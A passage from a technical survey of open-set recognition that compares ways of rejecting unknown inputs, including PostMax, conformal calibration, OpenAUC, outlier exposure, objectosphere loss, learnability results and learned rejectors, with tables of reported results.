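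Dividing the logit by the feature magnitude brings PostMax close to a cosine threshold. Apart from a constant, a logit is the product of the feature magnitude, the length of the class's weight vector and the cosine of the angle between the feature and weight vectors. The division therefore leaves roughly a cosine similarity, with the weight vector in place of a prototype.

### Are unknowns larger or smaller?

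Cruz and colleagues divide by the magnitude because they found that, in large networks trained on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, unknowns have larger feature magnitudes than known images. Studies of small networks with about ten classes had found the reverse, and earlier methods had relied on unknowns having small magnitudes.

They illustrate this with one class in ViT-H, a large network. The average magnitude was 3.5 for images of the class. For unknown images misclassified as that class, the averages in five collections ranged from 5.3 to 5.9. Suppose a known image and an unknown one both have a logit of 9, with magnitudes of 3.5 and 5.5. A threshold on the logit can't separate them, but dividing the logit by the magnitude gives scores of 2.6 and 1.6. Cruz and colleagues explain that unknowns produce strong responses in features that respond only weakly to images of the class. These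 responses result in a long vector and sometimes a high logit.

The finding does not hold for every network. Rabinowitz and colleagues, three of whom helped develop PostMax, see no consistent pattern, since some known classes have larger magnitudes than the unknowns and others have smaller. They compared PostMax with a threshold on the highest softmax probability, using five networks and four collections of unknowns, and PostMax had the higher overall accuracy in 19 of the 20 combinations. The exception was ResNet-50, an older network, on NINCO, a collection built to contain no ImageNet classes. PostMax scored 62.3% there and the softmax threshold scored 67.5%.

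Van den Bergh, Bisgin and colleagues (2026), in *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition*, trained their own networks on parts of ImageNet and found smaller magnitudes for unknowns. PostMax still improved on softmax, by up to 8.3 percentage points on a measure that combines classification with rejection, when the training had not deliberately manipulated the magnitudes. Larger magnitudes for unknowns therefore cannot be the whole reason PostMax works.

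Rabinowitz and colleagues offer another explanation. The network computes a logit by multiplying each feature by a weight, and for any one class many of the weights are close to zero. Features in which an unknown may look very odd can therefore have little effect on the logit, though they still affect the magnitude. The group's own method, COSTARR, is also a hand-written rule with a threshold on one score, but it uses this information more directly. It joins the feature vector to the weighted features and measures the cosine similarity between the result and the average for the predicted class. It then rescales that similarity and multiplies it by a rescaled logit. COSTARR had the highest accuracy in all 20 combinations and reached 69.3% where PostMax had failed.

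### Conformal calibration

The PostMax probability is roughly the share of correctly classified training images with a lower score, so a threshold of 0.05 should reject about 5% of similar images. But the curve fitted to the scores may fit badly, and networks tend to score their own training images too highly. Conformal calibration avoids both problems by counting the scores of known examples that the system has not used for anything else.

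Suppose there are n such examples, and a new known input arrives. If the new input is exchangeable with the examples, its score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the combined ranking. Now reject every input that scores below the k-th smallest of the n scores. Leaving ties aside, the new input falls below that score exactly when it takes one of the lowest k places, so the probability of a false rejection is

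k / (n + 1).

With 99 held-out examples, rejecting any input that scores below the fifth smallest of their scores falsely rejects, on average, 5 in 100 new inputs from known classes. This rate doesn't depend on the shape of the score distribution or the quality of the score, and it also holds for scores learned by a network.

The average is over both new inputs and possible sets of held-out examples. The rate for any one set can be above or below that average, and the last column shows how much it varies from set to set if the examples are independent.

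| Held-out examples | Reject scores below the | Average false rejection rate | Standard deviation between sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | smallest | 16.7% | 14.1 points |
| 19 | smallest | 5.0% | 4.8 points |
| 99 | 5th smallest | 5.0% | 2.2 points |
| 999 | 50th smallest | 5.0% | 0.7 points |

With five calibration examples, the smallest possible non-zero rate is one in six. A rate of 5% requires at least 19. Few-shot tasks are more limited because the same few examples must also form the prototype. If a class has five photographs and three are used for its prototype, only two remain for calibration, and the smallest non-zero rate rises to one in three.

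Pooling scores across classes allows a lower false-rejection rate. Five classes with five held-out examples each provide 25 scores, enough for a rate of one in 26, or 3.8%. That rate applies to known inputs as a whole, so a class with low scores may account for most of the false rejections. *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification* (2025) notes that some conformal methods aim for a stronger guarantee that holds for each class separately. With this simple rule, that guarantee requires enough held-out examples for every class.

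A calibrated threshold's guarantee holds only if the calibration and test data are exchangeable. A threshold calibrated on clear photographs of faces gives no assurance about blurred ones. Yao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Receiver Open-Set Radio Frequency Fingerprinting via Structure-Anchored Joint Adaptation*, describe the same problem in recognizing radio devices. They set the threshold using known devices recorded by one receiver and then used it with another. The new receiver's distortions lower the confidence scores of registered devices, which leads to false rejections. Retraining the network so that signals from the two receivers look alike can cause false acceptances, because it may also pull unregistered transmitters towards the known classes.

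Even when exchangeability holds, the calculation doesn't limit false acceptances, because it uses no unknown inputs. If unknowns had the same score distribution as known inputs, the rule with 99 examples would accept 95% of them on average, and its guarantee for known inputs would still hold.

### Whether a test should include the threshold

A method can rank inputs well but have a bad threshold, and researchers disagree about whether a test should penalize it for that. Wang, Xu and colleagues argue in *OpenAUC* (2022) that it should not, because the best threshold depends on the proportion of unknowns, which nobody knows during training. They want a single number that measures how well a method both classifies known inputs and rejects unknown ones, regardless of the threshold.

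Existing measures fail this test in different ways. AUROC does not measure whether the system names known inputs correctly. F-scores averaged over the known classes can stay the same when a system accepts more unknowns. Suppose a system gives a known input the wrong name and correctly rejects an unknown. If it instead rejected the known input and gave the unknown that same wrong name, its F-score would not change. A system that misnames enough known inputs could therefore make this exchange for every unknown, accepting them all without lowering its F-score.

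OpenAUC is the probability that the system would classify a random known input correctly and score it higher than a random unknown input. In the example with inputs P, Q, R and S, both known inputs have their highest similarity to the correct class, so OpenAUC equals the AUROC of 0.75. If R's highest similarity had been to the wrong class, OpenAUC would have dropped to 0.50 and AUROC would not have changed.

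OpenAUC also gives a lower bound on the share of unknowns that a particular threshold rejects. Wang, Xu and colleagues prove that if OpenAUC is k and a threshold rejects a share a of the known inputs, it must reject at least 1 − (1 − k)/a of the unknowns. With k = 0.95, this bound is one half at a = 0.10 and zero at a = 0.05. Even an excellent OpenAUC therefore guarantees very little about how many unknowns are rejected at the low false-rejection rates most users want.

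Cruz and colleagues accept the other requirements but reject independence from the threshold. An engineer who installs a system has to give it a threshold, and in their view a useful method must include a way of finding one. They also think that engineers usually have a rough idea of how many unknowns to expect. Their measure, operational open-set accuracy, starts from

accuracy(τ) = α · (share of known inputs accepted and named correctly) + (1 − α) · (share of unknowns rejected),

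where α is normally the proportion of known inputs in the test. They choose the τ that gives the highest accuracy on validation images and surrogate unknowns. They then fix it and measure the accuracy on new known images and on unknowns from other sources.

The main test used hard surrogates, which came from categories close to the ImageNet classes. PostMax had the highest operational accuracy with both networks on all seven collections of test unknowns. With the Hiera-H network, its lead over the highest softmax probability ranged from 0.1 points on NINCO to nearly 8 points on the easy unknowns.

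A second test reversed the roles, with easy surrogates for choosing the threshold and the hard categories among the test unknowns. These are the results for the hard categories:

| Network | Measure | PostMax | Highest softmax probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiera-H | AUROC | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Hiera-H | Operational accuracy | 0.634 | 0.673 |
| ConvNeXtV2-H | AUROC | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| ConvNeXtV2-H | Operational accuracy | 0.647 | 0.672 |

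PostMax ranked the images better, but its threshold, obtained from the easy surrogates, suited the hard unknowns less well. Someone choosing by AUROC would have picked the method that did worse in use. This result is the strongest evidence for including the threshold in the test.

The same result also shows how much operational accuracy depends on the set-up. The proportion of unknowns changed along with their difficulty. Cruz and colleagues chose the threshold using equal numbers of known and unknown images, but tested it on about 10,000 known images and 49,000 unknowns. If α followed those numbers, as it did in most of their experiments, a system that rejected everything would have scored 0.83 and beaten both methods. Some of the apparent false acceptances may also have been correct answers, because Rabinowitz and colleagues cite a finding that more than 40% of this family of test sets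 overlaps with the ImageNet classes. They therefore replaced the surrogates with images from another collection.

In *SmoothOperator*, Bahavan, Xia and colleagues (2026) decline to use operational accuracy. They study unknowns that differ from the known classes only in fine detail, such as other species of bird or other variants of aircraft. Surrogate unknowns often come from a different dataset, and they argue that a threshold chosen using such surrogates has no connection to the real boundary between known and unknown classes. They also object that operational accuracy requires a validation set. They instead report AUROC and the area under the curve of correct classifications against false acceptances.

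The first objection describes a real difficulty, but anyone who installs such a recogniser also faces it, and leaving it out of the test does not remove it. Bahavan and colleagues used images from other datasets as surrogate unknowns when they tuned a setting of their training method. Operational accuracy is more informative than a threshold-free measure for predicting how a system will perform, provided that the test repeats the measurement with several kinds of surrogate unknowns and several proportions of unknowns.

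### Evidence for one particular class

Bahavan and colleagues' results also show a weakness in PostMax that does not depend on the threshold. With every training method they tried, PostMax had a higher AUROC than softmax on easy unknown birds and aircraft but a lower AUROC on hard ones. With ConOSR training, for example, PostMax raised AUROC on easy aircraft from 82.8% to 86.9% and lowered it on hard aircraft from 77.7% to 76.0%. On cars, the AUROCs of the two scores differed by about a percentage point or less.

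Chen and colleagues studied confident false acceptances of unknowns that closely resemble known classes. Among unknowns to which the classifier gave a probability of at least 0.9, they measured the share that the system accepted. These errors are especially harmful where staff review only uncertain cases. On aircraft, replacing ResNet-50 with the stronger DINOv2 raised the share of known images that the system accepted and named correctly from 10% to 50%, but it also raised confident false acceptances from 48% to 87%.

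Their method, EGUR-A, takes the class that the classifier proposes and checks whether the image has enough support as a member of that class. There are four checks:

- the image is close enough to its nearest neighbours in the proposed class, with a separate limit for each class;
- it is clearly closer to them than to the examples of any other class;
- most of its nearest neighbours among all the known examples belong to the proposed class;
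- it is clearly closer to that class's prototype than to any other.

EGUR-A converts each result into a number between 0 and 1 and keeps only the lowest, so that a good result on one check cannot make up for failure on another. One minus this number is the local risk. A second quantity, the residual risk, measures how much of the embedding lies outside the directions in which known embeddings mostly vary. The final score is

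risk = w · local risk + (1 − w) · residual risk,

and the system accepts the image if the risk is no higher than a threshold calibrated on known images. The decision still comes down to one number and one cut-off, but the number now depends on how the proposed class's own examples are arranged.

Chen and colleagues compared EGUR-A with single-score methods, setting each threshold so that every method rejected the same share of known images. The strongest competitor was usually ViM, a score that also uses the residual. Each pair of figures below gives the rate of confident false acceptances, then the rate for all unknowns.

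| Images | Known images rejected | Softmax | ViM | EGUR-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 41.1% | 26.1% / 9.7% | 24.6% / 12.9% | 19.8% / 11.6% |
| Aircraft | 69.8% | 32.6% / 11.6% | 9.7% / 7.8% | 7.1% / 8.8% |
| ImageNet, hard unknowns | 23.8% | 84.7% / 24.1% | 36.0% / 11.6% | 33.6% / 12.7% |

EGUR-A made the fewest confident false acceptances on all three sets, though its lead over ViM was only 2 to 5 points. It did not have the lowest overall false acceptance rate on any of them, so its benefit is in which unknowns it rejects, not how many. On ImageNet, a simpler score without the class-specific checks did slightly better, with 32.3% confident false acceptances. The 500 known classes there overlap so much that their local surroundings provide little information.

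The price is high. EGUR-A rejected 70% of the known aircraft images, and accepted and correctly named only 27%.

Another experiment supports setting limits for each class. Using the four checks alone, EGUR-A accepted 24.1% of the confident unknowns on aircraft with per-class limits and 57.7% with one shared calibration. The shared calibration still rejected 65% of known images, compared with 70% for the per-class limits. In the plankton study, separate cut-offs made little difference. Aircraft variants may differ more in how tightly their images cluster than plankton classes do, or class-specific limits may matter more for close lookalikes than for unknowns in general.

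EGUR-A chooses the weight w without using any unknowns. If the residual risk is the steadier of the two on known images, w is 0.2. Otherwise, w is the weight that gives the best accuracy on known images, minus 0.2. Chen and colleagues say that this reduction corrects a bias towards the local checks. Without it, confident false acceptances on aircraft would have risen from 7.1% to 11.0%. Only results on unknowns can reveal such a bias, so the test data may have influenced the rule. However, the same rule also picked the best available weight on a held-out set of car photographs.

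Since the network stays frozen, no weight or threshold can separate an unknown from a known class if its embedding falls in the middle of that class. Chen and colleagues suggest training the network itself on unknowns that closely resemble known classes, so that the embeddings of knowns and unknowns are further apart before any rule is applied.

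## Training a classifier to recognise the unknown

Training the network can move unknowns away from the known classes, but only if the training data contain something to represent the unknowns. With thousands of labelled images per class, developers can train the whole network on known classes and surrogate unknowns together, so that it also learns to reject unknowns. The methods differ in where the surrogates come from and in their training objective. Most of them, including many described as end-to-end, still compare a score with a threshold when in use.

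### An extra class

The simplest method adds an extra class, K + 1, to the K known classes and gives that label to every surrogate. The loss for each training image, known or surrogate, is −log p, where p is the softmax probability of its correct label. After training, the system rejects an input when the extra class has the highest logit.

The extra logit replaces the threshold, so nobody has to choose one. Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018), in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, connect the method with a 1990 proposal to add a constant to the softmax denominator. That constant works like an extra class with the same logit for every input. Training the extra class lets its logit vary with the input.

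People still influence the balance of errors, though less directly, by choosing how many surrogates to train on and how much weight the loss gives them. Increasing either makes the network reject more inputs. In *Large-Scale Open-Set Classification Protocols for ImageNet*, Palechor, Bhoumik and Günther weighted the classes so that each counted equally despite the large number of surrogates. They later suspected that this had given the surrogates too little weight.

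Dhamija and colleagues raise the more basic objection that an extra class requires the network to put all unknowns in one region of the embedding space. A drawing and a rare breed of dog have to end up near each other, even if the dog looks much more like one of the known classes.

An extra class is also possible without any surrogates. Cheng, Zhang and Liu (2023), in *Unified Classification and Rejection*, train K binary classifiers, each of which separates one known class from all the others. If g₁ to g_K are their logits, the probability that an input is unknown is

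1 / (1 + e^g₁ + … + e^g_K).

The probability of the unknown class exceeds that of every known class when all K logits are below zero, meaning that each binary classifier gives its own class a probability below one half. The formula therefore sets the threshold at zero. The weakness is that every training image belongs to a known class, so the network never trains on an input that all K classifiers should reject. Cheng and colleagues try to compensate with prototypes, which confine each class to a limited region.

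### Placeholders for unknown classes

*Learning Placeholders for Open-Set Recognition* (Zhou, Ye and Zhan, 2021) introduced PROSER. This method adds a "dummy" output for unknowns to a trained classifier, then trains the classifier further on two kinds of example.

The first kind is an ordinary image of a known class. One part of the loss trains the network, as usual, to give the correct class the highest probability. Another part masks the correct class and trains the network to give the dummy the highest probability among the remaining classes. The network therefore learns to rank the correct class first and the dummy second. Zhou and colleagues reason that no known class is correct for an image of an unknown class, so the dummy should rank first.

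That step is an extrapolation, since nothing in this part of the training forces the known classes to score low on an unknown. The second kind of example gives it some support. The program takes two images from different classes, computes their vectors h₁ and h₂ at a middle layer of the network, and mixes them:

t · h₁ + (1 − t) · h₂,

where t is a random number between 0 and 1. It labels the mixture as unknown and passes it through the remaining layers. Mixing the pixels instead could produce something that resembles a third known class. Mixing in a middle layer costs almost no extra computation, but the surrogates all lie between known classes, and real unknowns may lie elsewhere.

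Zhou and colleagues call the dummy's logit an adaptive threshold because it differs from one input to the next. But PROSER has one more step. It adds a constant, the bias, to the dummy's logit, and sets that constant so that the system accepts 95% of known validation images. The system then rejects an input when

highest known logit − dummy logit < bias.

PROSER replaces the score in a hand-written rule with a learned one but keeps the threshold. A stated procedure sets the threshold without using any examples of unknown classes.

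The new score separates known from unknown inputs much better than the highest softmax probability does. With six classes of CIFAR-10 known and the other four unknown, AUROC rose from 67.7% to 89.1%; the best earlier method in the comparison had reached 83.1%. On Tiny ImageNet, with 20 known classes and 180 unknown ones, AUROC rose from 57.7% to 69.3%. Accuracy on known CIFAR-10 images was 92.6%, almost the same as an ordinary classifier's 92.8%. Zhou and colleagues took the baseline figures from earlier papers, so some of the gain may come from differences in training.

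### Training for low confidence

Another group of methods leaves the K outputs as they are and trains the network to be unsure about surrogates. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, draw the surrogates from a large collection of real images or texts. For a known image x of class y and a surrogate x′, the loss is

−log p_y(x) − λ · (1/K) · [log p₁(x′) + … + log p_K(x′)],

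where λ sets the weight of the surrogates (0.5 in the image experiments). The second part is smallest when the network gives every known class the same probability. With three known classes, a surrogate with probabilities of one third each adds 1.10 to the loss before weighting. One with probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 adds 3.08.

The network has no output for "unknown", so the system has to reject an image when its highest probability falls below a threshold. Outlier exposure makes this old rule work much better. The table gives averages over several test sets of unknowns. The second measure is the share of known images that the system wrongly rejects when its threshold is strict enough to reject 95% of unknowns.

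| Known images | AUROC before | AUROC after | Known images rejected before | Known images rejected after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.3% | 97.8% | 34.9% | 9.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.1% | 87.9% | 62.7% | 38.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 64.9% | 92.2% | 66.3% | 14.0% |
| Places365 | 66.5% | 90.6% | 63.5% | 28.2% |

Hendrycks and colleagues also gave the classifier a reject class. Training on the outliers improved this version too, but it was still less effective than thresholding the probabilities of the known classes.

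Dhamija and colleagues arrived at the same penalty on surrogates in the same year and named it the entropic open-set loss. They then extended it to the objectosphere loss, which also controls the feature magnitude ‖F‖ (the length of the feature vector). The extension adds

- for a known image: λ · max(ξ − ‖F‖, 0)²
- for a surrogate: λ · ‖F‖²

The loss penalises a known image if the magnitude of its feature vector is below a chosen minimum ξ, and a surrogate if the magnitude is above zero. If the last layer has no constant terms, a zero vector makes every logit zero, which gives every class the same probability. Both parts of the loss therefore pull surrogates towards the zero vector.

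In a small network that recognises handwritten digits, ordinary training gave known images an average magnitude of 95 and unknown characters an average of 32. Training with the objectosphere loss gave averages of 77 and 2. Here too the system needs a threshold, either on the highest probability or on that probability multiplied by the magnitude. PostMax divides by the magnitude instead, so a score that suits one way of training can be wrong for another.

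The next table shows the percentage of known images that each network accepted and named correctly when the threshold let through 1% of unknowns. The surrogates were handwritten letters for the digit network and half of the broad categories in CIFAR-100 for the CIFAR-10 network.

| Known and test unknowns | Ordinary training | Extra class | Entropic loss | Objectosphere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits and Devanagari characters | 7.8 | 75.3 | 95.8 | 96.6 |
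| Digits and CIFAR-10 images | 92.9 | 97.3 | 98.0 | 97.9 |
| CIFAR-10 and the rest of CIFAR-100 | 23.4 | 34.3 | 35.0 | 36.0 |
| CIFAR-10 and house numbers | 46.0 | 48.0 | 42.8 | 50.7 |

Multiplying by the magnitude raised the last two objectosphere figures to 43.3 and 54.5. The gains are very large for digits and modest for photographs. On house numbers, which do not resemble the surrogates, the entropic loss performed worse than training without surrogates.

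### Generated unknowns

A developer without a suitable collection of surrogates can train a second network to produce them, usually as part of a generative adversarial network (GAN). In a GAN, a generator makes artificial examples and a classifier learns to distinguish them from real ones. The generator's loss falls when the classifier labels artificial examples as real, so the generator's output becomes more realistic during training.

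Early versions brought little improvement. In the comparison by Zhou and colleagues, plain softmax had an AUROC of 67.7% on CIFAR-10. G-OpenMax, which trains OpenMax with generated examples, had 67.5%, and OSRCI, which generates images close to the boundaries between known classes, had 69.9%.

*OpenGAN* (2021) trains a binary classifier to separate known examples from unknowns, and passes the inputs that this classifier accepts to an ordinary K-way classifier. A binary classifier may overfit to the outliers the developer collected, because no collection spans everything the system might encounter. *OpenGAN* therefore supplements real outliers with generated ones to make the set of unknowns more varied. It can also work without real outliers, using only generated examples.

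If the generator succeeds completely, its examples are indistinguishable from known ones, and a classifier trained to reject them learns nothing useful. This kind of training therefore requires choosing an intermediate version of the classifier to keep, which *OpenGAN* does using a validation set. The classifier outputs a likelihood, so rejecting an example still requires a cut-off, even if it is only the default of one half.

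### Unknowns unlike the surrogates

A network trained to reject surrogate unknowns may have learned only what those surrogates look like. For years the standard tests could not reveal this, because they paired one collection of known images with one collection of unknowns, such as CIFAR-10 with house numbers. *Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Softmax of Scaled Cosine Similarity* (2019) notes that most methods also used samples from that collection of unknowns to choose their settings.

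Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, objected that the outliers available during training may differ from those that appear in use. Their test, OD-test, uses three datasets: one of known images, one of unknowns for tuning the detector, and one of different unknowns for testing it. It uses each collection of unknowns in turn for tuning and averages the accuracy on the others.

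Hendrycks and colleagues applied a similar restriction to an earlier GAN method, whose developers had tuned a new network for each collection of test unknowns. They used default settings and one network for all the collections. The generated images raised AUROC on CIFAR-10 only from 88.1% to 89.6%, and the share of known images rejected at the strict threshold worsened from 32.3% to 37.3%. Further training with real outliers lowered that share to 11.8%.

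It also matters whether the surrogates or the unknowns are more like the known classes. Dhamija and colleagues' digit network learned to reject CIFAR photographs when it was trained with letters as surrogates, but it did not learn to reject letters when the photographs were the surrogates. Photographs differ from digits in so many ways that the network can reject them without learning much about the shape of a digit.

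Palechor and colleagues varied the similarity of the classes in their experiments. They used the WordNet hierarchy, which arranges nouns by meaning, to build three protocols from ImageNet classes. Surrogates appear in training, but the unknown classes appear only in the test.

| Protocol | Known classes | Surrogates | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 116 kinds of dog | 67 other four-legged animals | 166 classes that are not animals |
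| P2 | 30 hunting dogs | 31 other hunting dogs | 55 other four-legged animals |
| P3 | 151 animals, plants and objects | 97 classes from the same categories | 164 classes from the same categories |

They trained a ResNet-50 on each protocol in three ways: with known classes only, with an extra class, and with the entropic loss. All three gave similar accuracy on known images when the system accepted everything. On new images of the surrogate classes, both methods that used surrogates in training beat ordinary training. This advantage almost disappeared on the unknown classes, except with the entropic loss in P1, which rejected many of the non-animals and almost never gave one a high score.

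The face projection that Günther and colleagues trained on people to ignore had failed on strangers in the same way.

In P2, the surrogates are closer to the known classes than the unknowns are, as letters are closer to digits than photographs are, yet they did not clearly help. One possible reason is that a network can tell one set of hunting dogs from another by details of coat and ear that have no bearing on whether an animal is a dog. Close surrogates may teach the network a precise boundary between the known classes and similar inputs without teaching it to reject other unknowns. The results might improve with better settings, since Palechor and colleagues did little tuning and say that both methods need more.

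### What a learner has to assume

Better training cannot remove this difficulty entirely. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) examines when a learner that sees only examples of known classes is sure to succeed, meaning that its error approaches that of the best available rule as the number of examples grows. The paper proves that success cannot be guaranteed for rejection if the learner may face any combination of known and unknown inputs, whereas it can be for ordinary classification without any assumption about how the inputs are distributed.

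An invented example shows why. Half of all inputs are unknown, and the known inputs are split evenly between a left region and a right region. In world A, every unknown falls on the left, with the same distribution as the known inputs there. In world B, every unknown falls on the right. In each world, the best rule rejects everything on the side with the unknowns. Its only errors are the known inputs on that side, which make up a quarter of all inputs.

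The known examples are identical in the two worlds, so the learner has to use the same rule in both:

| Rule | Error in world A | Error in world B |
|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 50% | 50% |
| Reject everything | 50% | 50% |
| Accept only the right | 25% | 75% |
| Accept only the left | 75% | 25% |

Any other rule also averages 50% over the two worlds, and a million more known examples would change nothing.

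*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extends the impossibility results to AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold. In the example, a score that ranks the right region above the left has an AUROC of 0.75 in world A and 0.25 in world B, and every score's AUROC averages 0.5 across the two worlds.

The unknowns in this example overlap with the known inputs. Fang and colleagues show that assuming no overlap is still not enough for the usual kinds of classifier, which are too inflexible to draw every boundary that the assumption allows. Under this assumption, the guarantee holds for fully connected neural networks only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet that condition in principle, but there are so many possible images that the guarantee has little practical value.

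Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, show that even a learner free to use any rule can fail. Their proof uses a very simple family of rules, each of which accepts every number between 0 and 1 except one. The unknowns all fall on the excluded number. A perfect rule exists, but no finite set of known examples is enough to identify it. This disproved a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that having a perfect rule in a sufficiently simple family would be enough for learning to succeed. Garov and Chaudhuri also prove that if a share α of the inputs is unknown, then for every learner there is some case where known and unknown inputs don't overlap but its expected error is still at least α(1 − α), which is 25% when half the inputs are unknown.

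Stronger assumptions make rejection learnable. If every unknown lies more than a distance d from every input that a known class could produce, and the learner knows d, it can accept exactly those inputs that lie within d of some training example. This rule never accepts an unknown, and it rejects fewer known inputs as examples accumulate. If the known inputs also occupy a region of limited and known size, Garov and Chaudhuri can state in advance how many examples are enough. Without that limit, the learner still succeeds eventually, but no single number of examples is enough in all cases.

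The assumption of a gap fits what Fang and colleagues call far unknowns, which differ from the known classes in both subject and style. Lookalikes are harder to reject. Garov and Chaudhuri show that a learner does not need a fixed gap if the two kinds of input do not overlap and the density of either one changes smoothly, at no more than a known rate. Too few unknowns can then lie close to the known inputs to cause many errors. Fang and colleagues conclude that rejection may not be learnable if lookalikes overlap with a known class.

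The learner for far unknowns is a fixed distance threshold, the crudest of the hand-written rules, and its cut-off is the assumed gap. The theory shows that information about unknowns has to come from outside the known examples, and in these proofs a person supplies it as a number. The theory doesn't show that this rule works better than a trained network in practice.

Surrogates are another way to supply it. The theorems do not cover learners that train on surrogates, so they leave open whether such learners can succeed. Surrogates help only if the real unknowns resemble them in some relevant way. For example, a learner with surrogates from the left region would accept only the right region. Its error would be 25% in world A and 75% in world B, where accepting everything would have given a lower error.

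### Whether broad surrogates are enough

Hendrycks and colleagues reply that training on a large and varied collection of real data can teach a network to reject kinds of unknowns absent from its training data. Their best evidence comes from a classifier of house numbers. After they trained it with photographs of natural scenes and objects as examples of unknowns, it became better at rejecting emojis and letters from street signs, which look nothing like those photographs. Averaged over all test unknowns, the share of house numbers that it rejected at the strict threshold fell from 6.3% to 0.1%.

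The variety of surrogate unknowns seems to matter more than their number. A CIFAR-10 classifier exposed to 10 surrogate classes from CIFAR-100 scored 78.5% on the area under the precision–recall curve, which is higher when the system detects unknowns with fewer false alarms. The score was 85.1% with 30 classes and 85.3% with 50, and more classes barely raised it further. Cutting a surrogate collection of 80 million web images to 50,000 made almost no difference. Using the ten CIFAR-10 classes as surrogates hardly improved a CIFAR-100 classifier, and surrogates made by adding noise to known images did not prepare a network for other unknowns.

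Even with varied surrogates, a network can learn to rely on superficial cues, such as differences in formatting. In Hendrycks and colleagues' experiments with text, the network could sometimes recognise the surrogates this way, and detection improved significantly once the researchers processed them to look more like the known texts. Giving more weight to the most difficult surrogates improved the rejection of difficult unknowns but slightly weakened the rejection of easy ones such as noise. Cheng and colleagues add that developers do not always have outlier data and can hardly guarantee that it covers every pattern.

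Hendrycks and colleagues made sure that no test image appeared among the surrogates, but a collection of 80 million web images probably contains many scenes, textures and objects of the same kinds as the test unknowns. If so, broad surrogates work partly because they leave fewer things unknown. That is a good reason to use them, but the test results then give less assurance about inputs that are rare on the web, such as a new type of defect on a production line.

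The gains are also smaller for close unknowns. Hendrycks and colleagues applied outlier exposure to a model that estimates the density of CIFAR-10 images. AUROC rose from 15.8% to 75.8% on house numbers and from 69.4% to 88.8% on textures, but only from 52.4% to 68.5% on CIFAR-100, whose classes are closest to the known ones. To reject 95% of the CIFAR-100 images, the model would still have had to reject 90% of the known images.

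P3's results also support this. Its surrogates came from the same broad categories as its unknowns, and they gave no clear benefit. P3 is not a decisive test of the reply, because it used only 97 surrogate classes, while Hendrycks and colleagues drew surrogates for their Tiny ImageNet classifier from roughly 22,000. On this evidence, a broad collection is a good defence against inputs that have little to do with the known classes. A developer who expects lookalikes should collect surrogates that resemble them, and should test the system on lookalike classes left out of training.

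## Training a separate accept-or-reject output

Most of the training methods above improve the score the network outputs but still use a threshold to decide whether to accept an input. A developer can instead train a second function, a rejector r(x), to make that decision. The system answers when r(x) is positive and rejects the input otherwise.

Most research on such rejectors concerns selective classification, in which every input belongs to a known class and the system tries to reject the inputs it would misclassify. Coverage is the share of inputs that the system answers, and selective error is the share of those answers that are wrong.

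### Why a confidence threshold can fall short

Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri make the theoretical case for a separate rejector in *Learning with Rejection* (2016). They consider two classes and, as in Chow's rule, assign a loss of 1 to a wrong answer and c to a rejection. The sign of a function h(x) gives the class, and its size |h(x)| gives the confidence. A confidence-based system rejects when |h(x)| is at or below a threshold. Their more general system trains h together with a rejection function r, each chosen from its own family of functions, so r need not depend on h.

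The difference matters when the classifier is too simple to fit the data. Cortes and colleagues illustrate this with inputs along a line, and an invented example shows the same effect in numbers. Each input is a number between 0 and 10. Out of 100 inputs,

- 40 lie between 0 and 4, half from class A and half from class B, in no pattern;
- 30 lie between 4 and 7, all from class A;
- 30 lie between 7 and 10, all from class B.

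The classifier can only place one boundary on the line, and its confidence is the distance from that boundary. The best place is at 7, with A on the left. This misnames 20 of the inputs below 4. Those inputs are also the farthest from the boundary, so the classifier is more confident about them than about any of the others. With c = 0.2, the penalties are:

| Rule | Errors | Rejections | Total penalty |
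|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary at 7, answer everything | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Boundary at 7, reject within 1 of it | 20 | 20 | 24 |
| Boundary at 3.5, reject within 3.5 of it | 0 | 70 | 14 |
| Boundary at 7, separate rule: reject below 4 | 0 | 40 | 8 |

The third row shows the best result that any threshold on distance can achieve here. Getting that result requires moving the boundary to a worse place and rejecting every input from the middle group, which the original classifier labeled correctly. The separate rejector is no more complex than the classifier, since it is also a single boundary on the line.

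The advantage disappears if confidence equals the true probability of the chosen class. That probability is 0.5 for inputs below 4 and 1 for all others, so a threshold of 0.8 rejects exactly the 40 inputs below 4 and also has a penalty of 8. Thresholding the true probability is Chow's rule, so no separate rejector could do better. *Learning to predict with a guaranteed error* proves that a threshold on the true expected error is also optimal when the user sets a maximum error instead of a rejection cost and wants the highest possible coverage.

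Confidence only has to rank inputs in the same order as the true probability, so the case for a separate rejector depends on how badly a real classifier's confidence ranks them.

Cortes and colleagues compared their separate rejector with a confidence threshold on seven standard datasets, with c = 0.25. The rejector had a lower average penalty on six, and the difference was statistically significant on five. On the skin dataset, the average penalty was 0.158 with the threshold and 0.043 with the rejector. When they adjusted the threshold so that both methods rejected the same share of inputs, the error on the skin inputs that were answered was 13.5% with the threshold and 3.0% with the rejector.

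One of the adjusted figures looks wrong. On the australian dataset, raising the share of inputs rejected from 13.6% to 17.2% supposedly increased the error rate on the remaining inputs from 8.1% to 34.9%. Rejecting more inputs cannot create errors among the rest, so the error rate could have risen to at most about 8.5%. The main comparison doesn't depend on this figure.

### Learning the rejector after the classifier

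Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Predictor-Rejector Multi-Class Abstention*, extended the theory to more than two classes. They studied training the classifier and rejector together, and also training the rejector afterwards while the classifier stays fixed. In the two-stage version, each training input adds to the rejector's loss

e^r(x) + c · e^(−r(x)) if the classifier misnames it, and c · e^(−r(x)) if not.

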